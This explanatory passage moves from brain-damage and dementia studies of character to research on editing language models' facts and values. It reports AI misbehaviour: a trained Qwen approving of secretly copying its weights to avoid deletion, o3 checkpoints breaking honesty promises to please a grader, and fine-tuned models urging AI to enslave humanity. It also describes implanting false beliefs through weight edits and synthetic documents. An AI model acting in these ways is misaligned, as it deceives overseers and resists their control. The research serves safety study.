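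Adults with ventromedial damage also know the rules they break, as the evaluation-circuit view predicts. When a researcher describes a social problem to them and gives them time, they can usually say what a person ought to do and what the consequences would be.

They may lack another kind of social knowledge, though. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients with ventromedial damage were worse than 23 healthy people at interpreting emotions that others expressed without words. Nine patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes did no worse than the healthy people. Someone who cannot see that his joke has hurt a colleague may keep telling it, even if he would hate to hurt her. Some of the patients' rudeness could therefore come from failing to recognize what other people feel, even if they care about them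 as much as before.

### Damage in infancy

People who suffer this damage as babies have not yet formed a character, so their cases show what the region contributes while a child is learning right from wrong. Neurologists at the University of Iowa studied two such people as young adults.

The first patient, a woman of 20, had been run over by a car when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but at three she hardly reacted to punishment. Her teachers thought she was intelligent. By 14 she had entered the first of several treatment centres, and over the years she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people. She had a baby at 18 and was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe in tumour surgery at three months. He ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts and neglected his child. Neither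 patient expressed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

Both patients had normal intelligence but, unlike people whose brains were damaged in adulthood, they reasoned poorly about right and wrong. When researchers gave them moral dilemmas, the patients mostly considered how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. A later study of early damage had similar results. Its patients approved unusually often of self-serving actions that broke moral rules or harmed others, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. One thought it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss.

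The contrast with E.V.R. suggests that people need evaluation circuits to acquire moral knowledge but can keep that knowledge without them. This fits the learned-concepts view well. If feelings become attached to a concept such as fairness through praise and blame, a child who barely reacts to either will have little reason to build her thinking around that concept. But two patients is a very small sample, and the man's injury covered much of his right frontal lobe, well beyond the ventromedial region. The woman's time in treatment centres may also have deprived her of the ordinary friendships in which teenagers learn to see another person's side.

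### Preferences that will not stay still

Moral conduct draws on so many abilities that it is hard to tell which one has failed. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah used a much simpler test, asking patients which of two famous people, two colours or two foods they preferred. Answering doesn't require planning, taking risks or reading faces, but the patients with ventromedial damage still made more circular choices. *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed* (2012) notes that the experiment included patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, which allowed Fellows and Farah to argue that the ventromedial region in particular was responsible.

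A person whose ranking keeps changing can make circular choices, so such choices do not prove that a person has no ranking. Suppose a man chooses many times between each pair of three pictures, A, B and C. Any ranking makes at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true. If he always follows his ranking at that moment, the shares of his choices that agree with the three statements can therefore add up to no more than 200%. If he picks A over B, B over C and C over A 60% of the time each, the total is 180%, and a shifting ranking could explain his choices. If each share were 80%, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

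In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) argue that earlier studies could not tell irrational choices from variable ones. To separate the two, they asked patients with ventromedial damage, patients with other frontal damage and healthy people to choose repeatedly among artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. The ventromedial patients changed their minds more often than the others, but their choices were consistent with transitive preferences.

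The damage also has only a small effect on such choices. The review *Economic and social values in the brain* notes that these patients still make decisions readily, and that some studies have found no circularity at all. These findings count against the view that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores people's values, because patients who had lost it on both sides should then have no preferences left, or at least choose nearly at random. More probably the region helps to keep a preference steady, or to bring the relevant considerations to bear on it, while other parts of the brain supply much of its content.

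Inconsistent choices don't reliably distinguish patients like E.V.R. from amnesic patients, since people with hippocampal damage also make circular choices between candy bars. E.V.R. and a typical amnesic patient differ in how they live. Unstable preferences could still partly explain E.V.R.'s troubles, because changing one's mind from day to day is harmless when the choice is between painters but does great harm when it is about a job or a marriage.

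### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia damages the same part of the brain gradually and in many more people. Its most common form, the behavioural variant, usually begins before age 65. Patients become apathetic, tactless or unsympathetic, often at a stage when people with Alzheimer's disease mainly forget things.

Chatzidimitriou, Moraitou and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an integrative model of functional impairment*, studied 146 people with a mild form of this disease. Relatives or friends rated the patients' personalities and how well they managed everyday tasks such as paying bills. Patients with a smaller right superior frontal gyrus, a strip along the top of the frontal lobe, scored lower on tests of thinking, and those with lower scores managed everyday tasks less well. Apathy was also linked to poor everyday functioning, both directly and through lower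 conscientiousness. A patient may therefore leave a bill unpaid because he cannot work out what to do with it or because he no longer minds. The researchers measured everything at about the same time, so they cannot say which change came first. An apathy score also doesn't show whether a patient has stopped caring or, like K.C., rarely starts anything.

Studies of moral judgement give clearer signs of a change in what patients count as wrong. The review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports that people with the behavioural variant judge acts mainly by their outcomes. They often treat accidental harm as deliberate and attempted harm as acceptable. Like adults with ventromedial damage, they are also more willing than healthy people to harm one person for a greater good. McCormick and colleagues note that hippocampal damage has the opposite effect. But a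 patient who cannot work out what someone intended has to judge by outcomes, whatever his values, so only some of these answers are evidence of a change in values.

### What makes a patient seem a different person

Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives and friends of patients with neurodegenerative diseases whether the patient still seemed to be themselves. They recruited these participants through online support groups, and most were wives or husbands who saw the patient every day. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease. The ALS patients served as a comparison because the disease mainly destroys control of the muscles.

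The relatives rated how severe symptoms such as memory loss were, and how far the patient had changed on 64 traits since falling ill. They used a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). Strohminger and Nichols compared the 15 traits that other volunteers had judged most relevant to morality, such as honesty and compassion, with the 15 least relevant, such as humour and curiosity. Four questions then asked about identity. The average answers were:

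| Question | Motor neurone disease | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| How deep are the changes? (0 to 100) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How far has the illness impaired daily life? (1 to 5, for comparison) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

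The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so disability alone does not explain the differences in perceived identity. The gap between frontotemporal dementia and motor neurone disease was 1.54 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study. The gap was 1.05 between Alzheimer's disease and motor neurone disease, and 0.45 between the two dementias.

Strohminger and Nichols next estimated the effect of each change on perceived change of identity, holding the others constant. For each standard deviation of moral change, perceived change of identity was 0.73 standard deviations greater. Loss of language had a smaller effect (0.15), and memory loss (−0.03), change in the non-moral traits (−0.005) and depression (0.03) had almost no effect. Among the frontotemporal patients alone, moral change, measured by symptoms such as antisocial behaviour and reduced empathy,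 had an effect of 0.80.

The result for memory is less secure than it first appears. In the main analysis, the relatives judged moral change on 15 traits but memory loss on a single five-point scale. A single rating is noisier, and noise tends to make an effect look smaller. When the researchers combined five ratings of different kinds of memory for the Alzheimer's patients, the estimated effect of memory loss rose to 0.28, compared with 0.52 or 0.56 for moral change in the same patients (the paper gives both figures). The memory effect was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. But with only 114 patients, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. Moral change clearly mattered more to the relatives than memory loss, though memory loss may have mattered somewhat.

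The study measured relatives' perceptions and did not test the patients' values. A wife can see that her husband takes food from other people's plates, but not whether he has stopped respecting them or can no longer stop himself. If the marriage has gone badly, her feelings may also lead her to call him both less kind and more like a stranger. Strohminger and Nichols tested this possibility and found that their data fitted better if the change of identity damaged the relationship than if the reverse were true. The relatives answered all the questions in one sitting, so this comparison cannot establish which change came first.

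"Not the same person" can also mean "very different from before". *The moral self and moral duties*, which reports experiments on imagined brain transplants, acknowledges that its design cannot fully separate judgements of similarity from judgements of identity. This ambiguity matters less for the question of where values are located than for Locke's question, because in either sense the relatives were reporting a large change in conduct, and the patients with the most severe memory loss were not especially likely to show it.

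Memory may matter more to patients' own sense of who they are. Scientific American's *Morals, Not Memories, Define Who We Are* describes a 2004 study in which Alzheimer's patients answered the question "Who am I?" Those with poorer memory of their own lives gave fewer distinct answers, and vaguer ones. In *Who am I?*, El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022) gave a similar task to people with behavioural frontotemporal dementia. These patients produced fewer statements than healthy people, but about the same mix of physical, social and psychological descriptions. Fewer statements need not mean a weaker sense of self, because an apathetic patient may say less about any subject.

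### When general knowledge goes

Most amnesic patients still know what a promise or a bribe is. The learned-concepts view therefore predicts that they will keep their values, and K.C.'s good manners are consistent with it. Semantic dementia is a much harder test of the view because it gradually destroys the concepts themselves. If valuing loyalty depends on having the concept of loyalty, patients should gradually lose both together, while a liking for sugar or a familiar tune might last longer.

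Clinicians describe changes of this general kind. People with semantic dementia often become rigid in their routines, narrow in their interests and fussy or odd about food, and many grow colder towards their families. But the disease tends to spread from the front of the temporal lobes to the amygdala and the underside of the frontal lobes, so a patient's coldness may come from damage to evaluation circuits rather than from the loss of concepts. Memory for events does not stay intact either. McCormick and colleagues describe a patient whose memories were still vivid early in the disease but no longer vivid a year later.

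D.B. and K.R., who had other illnesses, lost much of their general knowledge but could still describe their own traits consistently. Their cases suggest that trait summaries do not depend on the rest of a person's general knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about conduct, particularly because K.R. had not noticed that her character had changed.

Strohminger and Nichols's data bear on conduct a little more directly. They asked relatives of Alzheimer's patients how much each patient had forgotten about the meanings of things. This rating did not by itself predict whether the patient seemed a different person. But relatives may confuse losing a word with losing the idea behind it. A woman who can no longer explain what "honest" means may still hand back the extra change in a shop. If she does, either her honesty has become a habit that no longer needs the concept, or she has kept more of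 the concept than she can express. Researchers could learn more by following patients for several years and checking whether they lose their likings and scruples in the same order as the corresponding knowledge.

### Patient R

The case of a man called R complicates the idea that the medial prefrontal cortex holds a person's self. In 1980, when he was 28, a herpes infection destroyed much of his brain. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) estimated that he had lost about 90% of his insula, which monitors the state of the body, and about 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion and motivation. His medial prefrontal cortex was gone on the right and badly damaged on the left. If any of these regions were essential to knowing oneself, R should have had serious difficulty doing so.

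He recognised himself in every ordinary photograph, including some taken decades after he fell ill, but missed half of them when the researchers cropped them to show only his face. He called himself a "normal person with a bad memory". He filled in the Big Five Inventory twice, a year apart, and his answers had a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for 53 healthy people. Like most people, he described himself favourably. He said that 38% of the positive traits on a long list were very much like him, and none of the negative ones.

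R considered himself introverted and about average in agreeableness and conscientiousness. His mother and sister rated him as more outgoing, high in agreeableness and low in conscientiousness, and the researchers, who had known him for years, also found him extraverted. His family said that R's description was closer to the quiet, reserved man he had been before the infection. Philippi and colleagues suggest that he could not update his picture of himself because the infection had also destroyed his hippocampi. His self-description was stable for the same reason as K.R.'s, so we cannot use it to judge whether his character had survived.

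R's case is therefore good evidence that a person can keep a self-description without a working medial prefrontal cortex. But it doesn't show that damage there leaves character unchanged, because his character changed a great deal. He approached strangers without hesitation, and his family thought he was happier than he had ever been. Because so much of his brain was missing, nobody can say which part of the damage caused these changes.

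Even so, the change was far from total. R told dirty jokes to men but never when women were present, so he still considered other people's feelings to some extent. He defined selfishness as "trying to take too much" and not sharing with others. He still loved the rock music of the 1960s. Because he never felt full, he would eat until he was sick unless somebody stopped him. Yet he carefully avoided sweets and sugary drinks, as he had learned to do when he developed diabetes in his early teens.

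## Whether changing a model's facts changes what it prefers

Patient R's infection damaged many parts of his brain at once, but researchers can change a single fact in a language model and check whether its choices change too. Those who see character as a separate component expect changes only in choices that rely on the fact, while those who think goals follow from beliefs expect wider effects.

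### How a weight edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an early and influential method of knowledge editing called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". Then they scrambled the input for the words "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the scrambled run many times, restoring one of the original activations each time, to see which ones made the right answer likely again.

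Scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each word separately.

Meng and colleagues treat this part of a layer as a store of keys and contents. The layer turns the activations at "Needle" into a list of numbers, the key *k*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*. The result is a second list, *v* = *Wk*, which encodes what the model has learned about the Space Needle. Programmers call *v* a "value", meaning only what a key retrieves.

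To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher changes what its key retrieves:

1. Run the model on the name after 50 short random openings and average the resulting keys. Call the average *k*₁.
2. Search for a list of numbers, *v*₁, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the old content. The search also penalises any change in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
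3. Replace *W* with a new matrix, *W*′, that returns *v*₁ for the key *k*₁.

The formula for the new matrix is:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The top of the fraction is the gap between the content the researcher wants and the content the layer returns now. When the layer multiplies *k*₁ by *W*′, the bottom of the fraction cancels out and the result is *Wk*₁ + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁), which is *v*₁. Meng and colleagues estimated the matrix *C* from Wikipedia to summarise the keys that ordinary text produces. Including *C* makes the edit rely on what is unusual about *k*₁, so it disturbs other keys as little as possible. The change is "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

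An edit affects other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with *k*₁. Suppose, for simplicity, that *C* makes no difference and *k*₁ is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) has no overlap, so the layer returns the same content as before. A subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the change, and the model may start to place that subject in Paris too.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct. The model preferred the correct answer for 78.1% of these before editing, 75.4% after editing, and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the false fact instead.

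The edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, because the model stores the two associations separately. Meng and colleagues studied links between a subject and a property, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Moral judgements differ even more from the facts they edited.

### Rewriting moral judgements

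In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested ROME and several other editing methods on moral judgements, mostly in GPT-2 XL, by then an old and small model. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 test cases based on four ethical traditions, which stress duties, caring relationships, virtues or consequences. Each case pairs an action with a likely verdict and an unlikely one. For example, an edit should make the model describe cheating on an exam as an illustration of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty".

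The researchers counted how often the new word became the model's first choice, using the original sentence, then a new description of the action, then a new verb. These are the averages over 1,200 edits:

| Method | Original sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63% | 16% | 18% |
| ROME | 100% | 27% | 79% |
| LoRA (trains a small set of added weights) | 100% | 86% | 93% |
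| SERAC (sends relevant questions to a second model) | 100% | 75% | 73% |
| IKE (puts examples of the edit in the prompt) | 100% | 81% | 57% |

ROME changed the original sentence every time but usually failed when the researchers described the action differently, for example as "bending the rules during an exam". A person who no longer thought cheating was dishonest would not change their mind if somebody called it bending the rules, so by this test ROME edited a sentence rather than a value.

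Ripa and Davies suggest that a model may spread its moral reasoning more widely through its weights than its factual knowledge. They also give a simpler explanation for the failure. ROME computes its key from the wording of the action, so a new description of the same action produces a different key. A factual edit could fail in the same way, since a model edited to place "the Space Needle" in Paris might not place "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" there. The success of SERAC and IKE isn't evidence of where a model stores its morals, because both leave the original weights unchanged.

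An edit about stealing from a shop should not stop a model from regarding fraud as criminal. Across such related cases, the probability of the original verdict changed by less than 0.003 on average with every method, but a probability that starts near zero cannot fall much. Ripa and Davies found that, for care and virtue ethics, the unedited model gave the usual verdict hardly any more probability than the unusual one. In about half the cases, GPT-2 XL may not have held the judgement that the edit was supposed to replace.

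The new verdicts also do not always conflict with the old ones. Cheating can be both dishonest and creative, and paying for wildlife conservation can protect both biodiversity and tourism. An edited model could call cheating creative and still count it as wrong. CounterMoral cannot show whether it does, because it tests only which word comes next. A researcher could find out by asking the edited model to advise a student who has come across the exam paper, and comparing its advice with the original model's.

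Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, came closer to testing behavior. Their BehaviorBench collection has 1,001 scenarios, including one in which a student discussing a group project can share the credit or exaggerate his own part. The researchers edited either what a model said it would do in a scenario or how it judged an act. Both kinds of edit worked about equally well, and a single edit also shifted the model's answers about other scenarios.

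The edits hardly affected what the model knew. Llama 3 8B answered 33.0% of a set of factual questions correctly before ROME edits towards bad conduct, and 33.5% after. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell from 85.2% to 84.6%. This fits the view that character is a component researchers can change separately. It also shows that an edit can have wide moral side effects that CounterMoral's measure would not detect.

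It is less clear that the edited models had come to prefer wrongdoing. The scenarios include roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable acts, so a model that gave every act the same verdict would be right about half the time. A fall in accuracy could mean that the edit had damaged the model's ability to judge the acts, or had made it repeat one answer. Huang and colleagues describe the models as agents, but the tests consist of text, and a model that answers that it would take all the credit may not do so when it writes the report.

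### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

An edit that changes only a few of a model's sentences is unlikely to change its goals, whichever view is right. A fair test requires a belief that the model uses and defends as it does its other beliefs. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief depth and measures whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether it keeps the belief when challenged, and whether its activations represent the fact like ordinary knowledge.

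They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour. Others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared three methods:

- a prompt that asserted the fact, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible
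- AlphaEdit, a more recent method of calculated weight editing
- synthetic document fine-tuning, on 40,000 documents that assumed the fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages

One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents usually answered as if the false fact were true. The AlphaEdit models often picked up one consequence of a fact without the others, and did poorly on all three kinds of task.

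The researchers then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Models that had only read the prompt often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, unless it was one of the absurd facts, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

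The implanted beliefs were sometimes inconsistent. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple program that learns to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. The probe usually classified the implanted facts as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted facts, could pick out most of the false ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated just before. Only the most plausible implanted facts therefore passed every test.

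Training a model on documents to change a belief also changes other things about the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after narrow training, including training on false facts, and shows that the difference in activations reveals what the training was about, even on the first few words of unrelated text. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that a model trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. A change in such a model's choices could come from these side effects rather than from the new belief.

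The baking experiment shows how a deep belief can change a model's conduct without changing its goal. The model writes code for a 450°F oven, but it is still trying to help its user bake a cake. Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what is right or good, so their results show that researchers can implant a deep belief, but not that doing so changes what a model prefers.

### Teaching a model that AIs are moral persons

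A small experiment with Qwen3-32B used a belief with obvious moral consequences. The experimenter invented a Machine Cognition Consortium, a group of university researchers who assess 14 advanced AI systems in 2027 and conclude that 11 of them are moral persons, with interests that their owners must respect. The systems are "long-horizon" agents, which work for long periods and keep their memories. The experimenter trained Qwen on 6,903 documents written as if this had happened. Qwen then scored highly on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests of how deeply a model holds a belief.

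The next test used a story about an AI that steals from its user's bitcoin wallet and says it deserves the money for degrading, unpaid work. The experimenter asked each version of the model 50 questions about the story, and another model judged which side each answer favored. Almost none of the original Qwen's answers favored the AI, compared with 38% of the trained version's. The share was even higher for the original model when its prompt included a summary of the invented report.

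An automated auditor then held long conversations with the original and the trained model in seven scenarios, usually five times each. In an interview about AI welfare, the trained model answered very differently from the original. It called itself a moral person, although the report covered only certain other systems, and in one conversation it approved of secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. It still said that disabling a shutdown mechanism would be wrong.

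In five workplace scenarios, the trained model behaved much like the original. In one, it could make unauthorised payments to an AI that complained about its work. In another, it was asked to divide a scarce resource between a human and an AI with equal needs. The seventh scenario, in which it found evidence that a company was mistreating AIs, was hard to interpret because the trained model kept inventing the results of actions it had not taken.

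The model may have failed to recall the belief in the workplace scenarios. The trained Qwen did not object when a user said he planned to delete an annoying language model, but when he added that it was a long-horizon agent, Qwen brought up the Consortium and treated the deletion as a serious moral decision. Many of the questions that measured belief depth contained the same phrase, so they may have overstated how widely the model would apply the belief. Reminding the model of the report in the workplace scenarios would help show whether it failed to recall the belief or the belief has little influence on its conduct. The experimenter had not yet run the audits with the summary in the prompt.

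Even the change in the bitcoin answers may not be a change in values. As in the umbrella example, Qwen may have cared about moral persons all along and only learned that there were more of them. But calling something a moral person is partly a value judgment, because it means that its interests count, and the documents made this claim explicitly. The experiment therefore taught Qwen part of the attitude it then measured.

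A better test of the view that goals follow from beliefs would teach the model only facts, such as how consistently the systems pursue their own projects, and leave it to infer the moral conclusion.

### Stated opinions and implanted facts

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares teaching a model facts with teaching it opinions. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. Their answers changed most on direct political questions and less on topics further from politics, but the training also affected the models' performance on a separate gender-bias task.

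In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis as facts. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour on practical tasks did not change.

One would expect this if conversations train a model's character and documents train its knowledge. A model can learn that factory farms are cruel and still recommend the cheapest chicken, if it gives animal suffering little weight or does not connect it with a request for a recipe. But the two experiments also differed in their subjects, practical tasks and kinds of text, and the kind of text may explain much of the result. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that models apply new knowledge much more widely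 when they learn it from questions and answers than from articles.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training four models: one on opinions in conversations, one on the same opinions in articles, one on facts in conversations and one on the same facts in articles. If training on facts did not affect how either model handled practical tasks, the difference between facts and opinions would not be due to format.

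One result suggests that training a model on factual questions and answers can change its views on subjects the training text doesn't cover. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on explanatory material from American think tanks, using 147 examples from right-leaning organisations for one model and 92 from left-leaning ones for another. The texts were dry, defensible accounts of subjects such as tax and the minimum wage, but the models' politics shifted on other subjects too. The facts themselves may not have caused this. An organisation's choice of questions and emphasis reveals its politics, and a model may have learned to answer like someone who would write such material. Because the researchers trained only one model on each collection, they do not treat the result as a measure of how far the effect spreads.

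A model's political answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from coastal areas of the United States and another to prefer Southern teams. He expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both models' political answers differed greatly from the original model's, but they mostly changed in the same way, with no clear lean to the left or right. If he had compared only one of them with the original, the change might have seemed to come from the particular teams it was trained to prefer.

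In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied the neurons of language models to find out why training on one political topic affects a model's stance on others. They found some neurons that influence its stance on many topics and others that influence its stance on only one. If training on a single issue alters the neurons that affect many topics, the model's opinions on unrelated issues can change without it learning anything new about them.

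### Using a false belief to reveal a disposition

Changing a model's beliefs can also show what it was already trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models try to satisfy the grader, the automated program that scores their work during training. A model with this aim behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore made models believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

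Researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had responded, so the model had no example to imitate. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because models often recognise preferences stated there as a test.

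The researchers applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor to be honest and can finish its work only by breaking the promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

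Højmark and colleagues usually compare such figures in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of broken promises. On this scale, 87% is 1.90 and 9% is −2.31, a gap of 4.21 for the late version, compared with only 0.75 for the early version. Log-odds are useful because even a belief with a strong influence may only slightly change a percentage that is already close to 0 or 100.

Both copies of the late version presumably cared equally about the grader's approval, because they were identical until they read the documents. Changing a fact turned a model that usually kept its promise into one that usually broke it, and its goals didn't need to change for this to happen. The growth between the early and late versions, however, suggests that training on rewards had strengthened the disposition itself.

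The method needs two parties with opposing preferences because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must want the law followed, and adopted the style. When the parties' preferences were opposed, the method correctly identified whether each of three specially trained models aimed to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, at least on short programming tasks.

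On the early version of o3, both sets of mirrored documents reduced the rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much talk of honesty in the documents made the model more honest, whatever it came to believe about the grader. In a simpler experiment with only one set, researchers might have attributed the whole drop to the new belief.

The moral-personhood experiment compared the trained Qwen only with the original, not with a copy trained on documents in which the Consortium decides that AIs are not moral persons. Some of the 38% may therefore come from training on thousands of documents about the interests of AIs, regardless of their conclusion, and a comparison with such a copy would show how much.

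Training two copies of a model for every belief is expensive, so researchers have tested only a few beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, their model treated new ones as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact. If the method improves, researchers could check thousands of beliefs for effects on a model's choices, instead of picking a few that seem likely to matter.

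### Deleting facts

Researchers do not appear to have tested whether deleting facts from a model changes its values. Developers want to remove some knowledge, such as how to make dangerous substances, and one approach is to train the model on plausible falsehoods that replace the truth. If the model's choices changed afterwards, the cause could be the new false belief rather than the loss of the true one.

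Suppose a model recommends free-range eggs because it has learned how little room a caged hen has. If researchers removed that knowledge, the model would probably stop recommending them, but its concern for hens might remain. The researchers could check by describing the cages in the prompt. If the model went back to free-range eggs at once, its concern had only lacked a fact to act on. If it understood the description and still had no preference, the deletion had probably damaged the concern as well. The researchers would also need to test a copy that had lost a similar number of unrelated facts, in case any deletion made the model's choices less reliable.

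Testing the learned-concepts view requires deleting a whole concept rather than a single fact. On that view, removing one fact about hens should matter little, but a model that lost the concept of suffering should lose the values that depend on it. A prompt could not easily restore those values, because the model would no longer understand the prompt's explanation.

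## Whether training can change a model's dispositions and leave its knowledge in place

Editing a fact in a language model often leaves its choices on other subjects unchanged. Researchers have also tried the reverse, training a model to behave differently and then testing what it still knows and can do. If a model's character is a separate component, this training should change its conduct but leave its knowledge intact. If the two depend heavily on each other, a large change in conduct should also make the model lose facts and skills.

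### Bad conduct that spreads from a narrow task

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in January 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the trained one did so more than 80% of the time. The trained model also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity when researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts.

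Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. They also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Nature Asia, it is still unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to others.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two control experiments, in which Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. Writing flawed code for a class takes the same skill as slipping flaws into a customer's product, but the purpose is different. The models seem to have learned the purpose implied by the examples as well as the skill.

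The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life.

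GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 public models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models it was tried on more misaligned. But this is weaker evidence that bad conduct spreads, because some of the test sentences were about harm and safety, which the medical training had already covered.

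### Whether ability survives

A model could give bad answers after training because the training damaged it rather than changed its character. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to distinguish these explanations by training eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets. They tested each model for eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject it was trained on. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a copy on the same prompts with good answers, and the conduct of these copies hardly changed.

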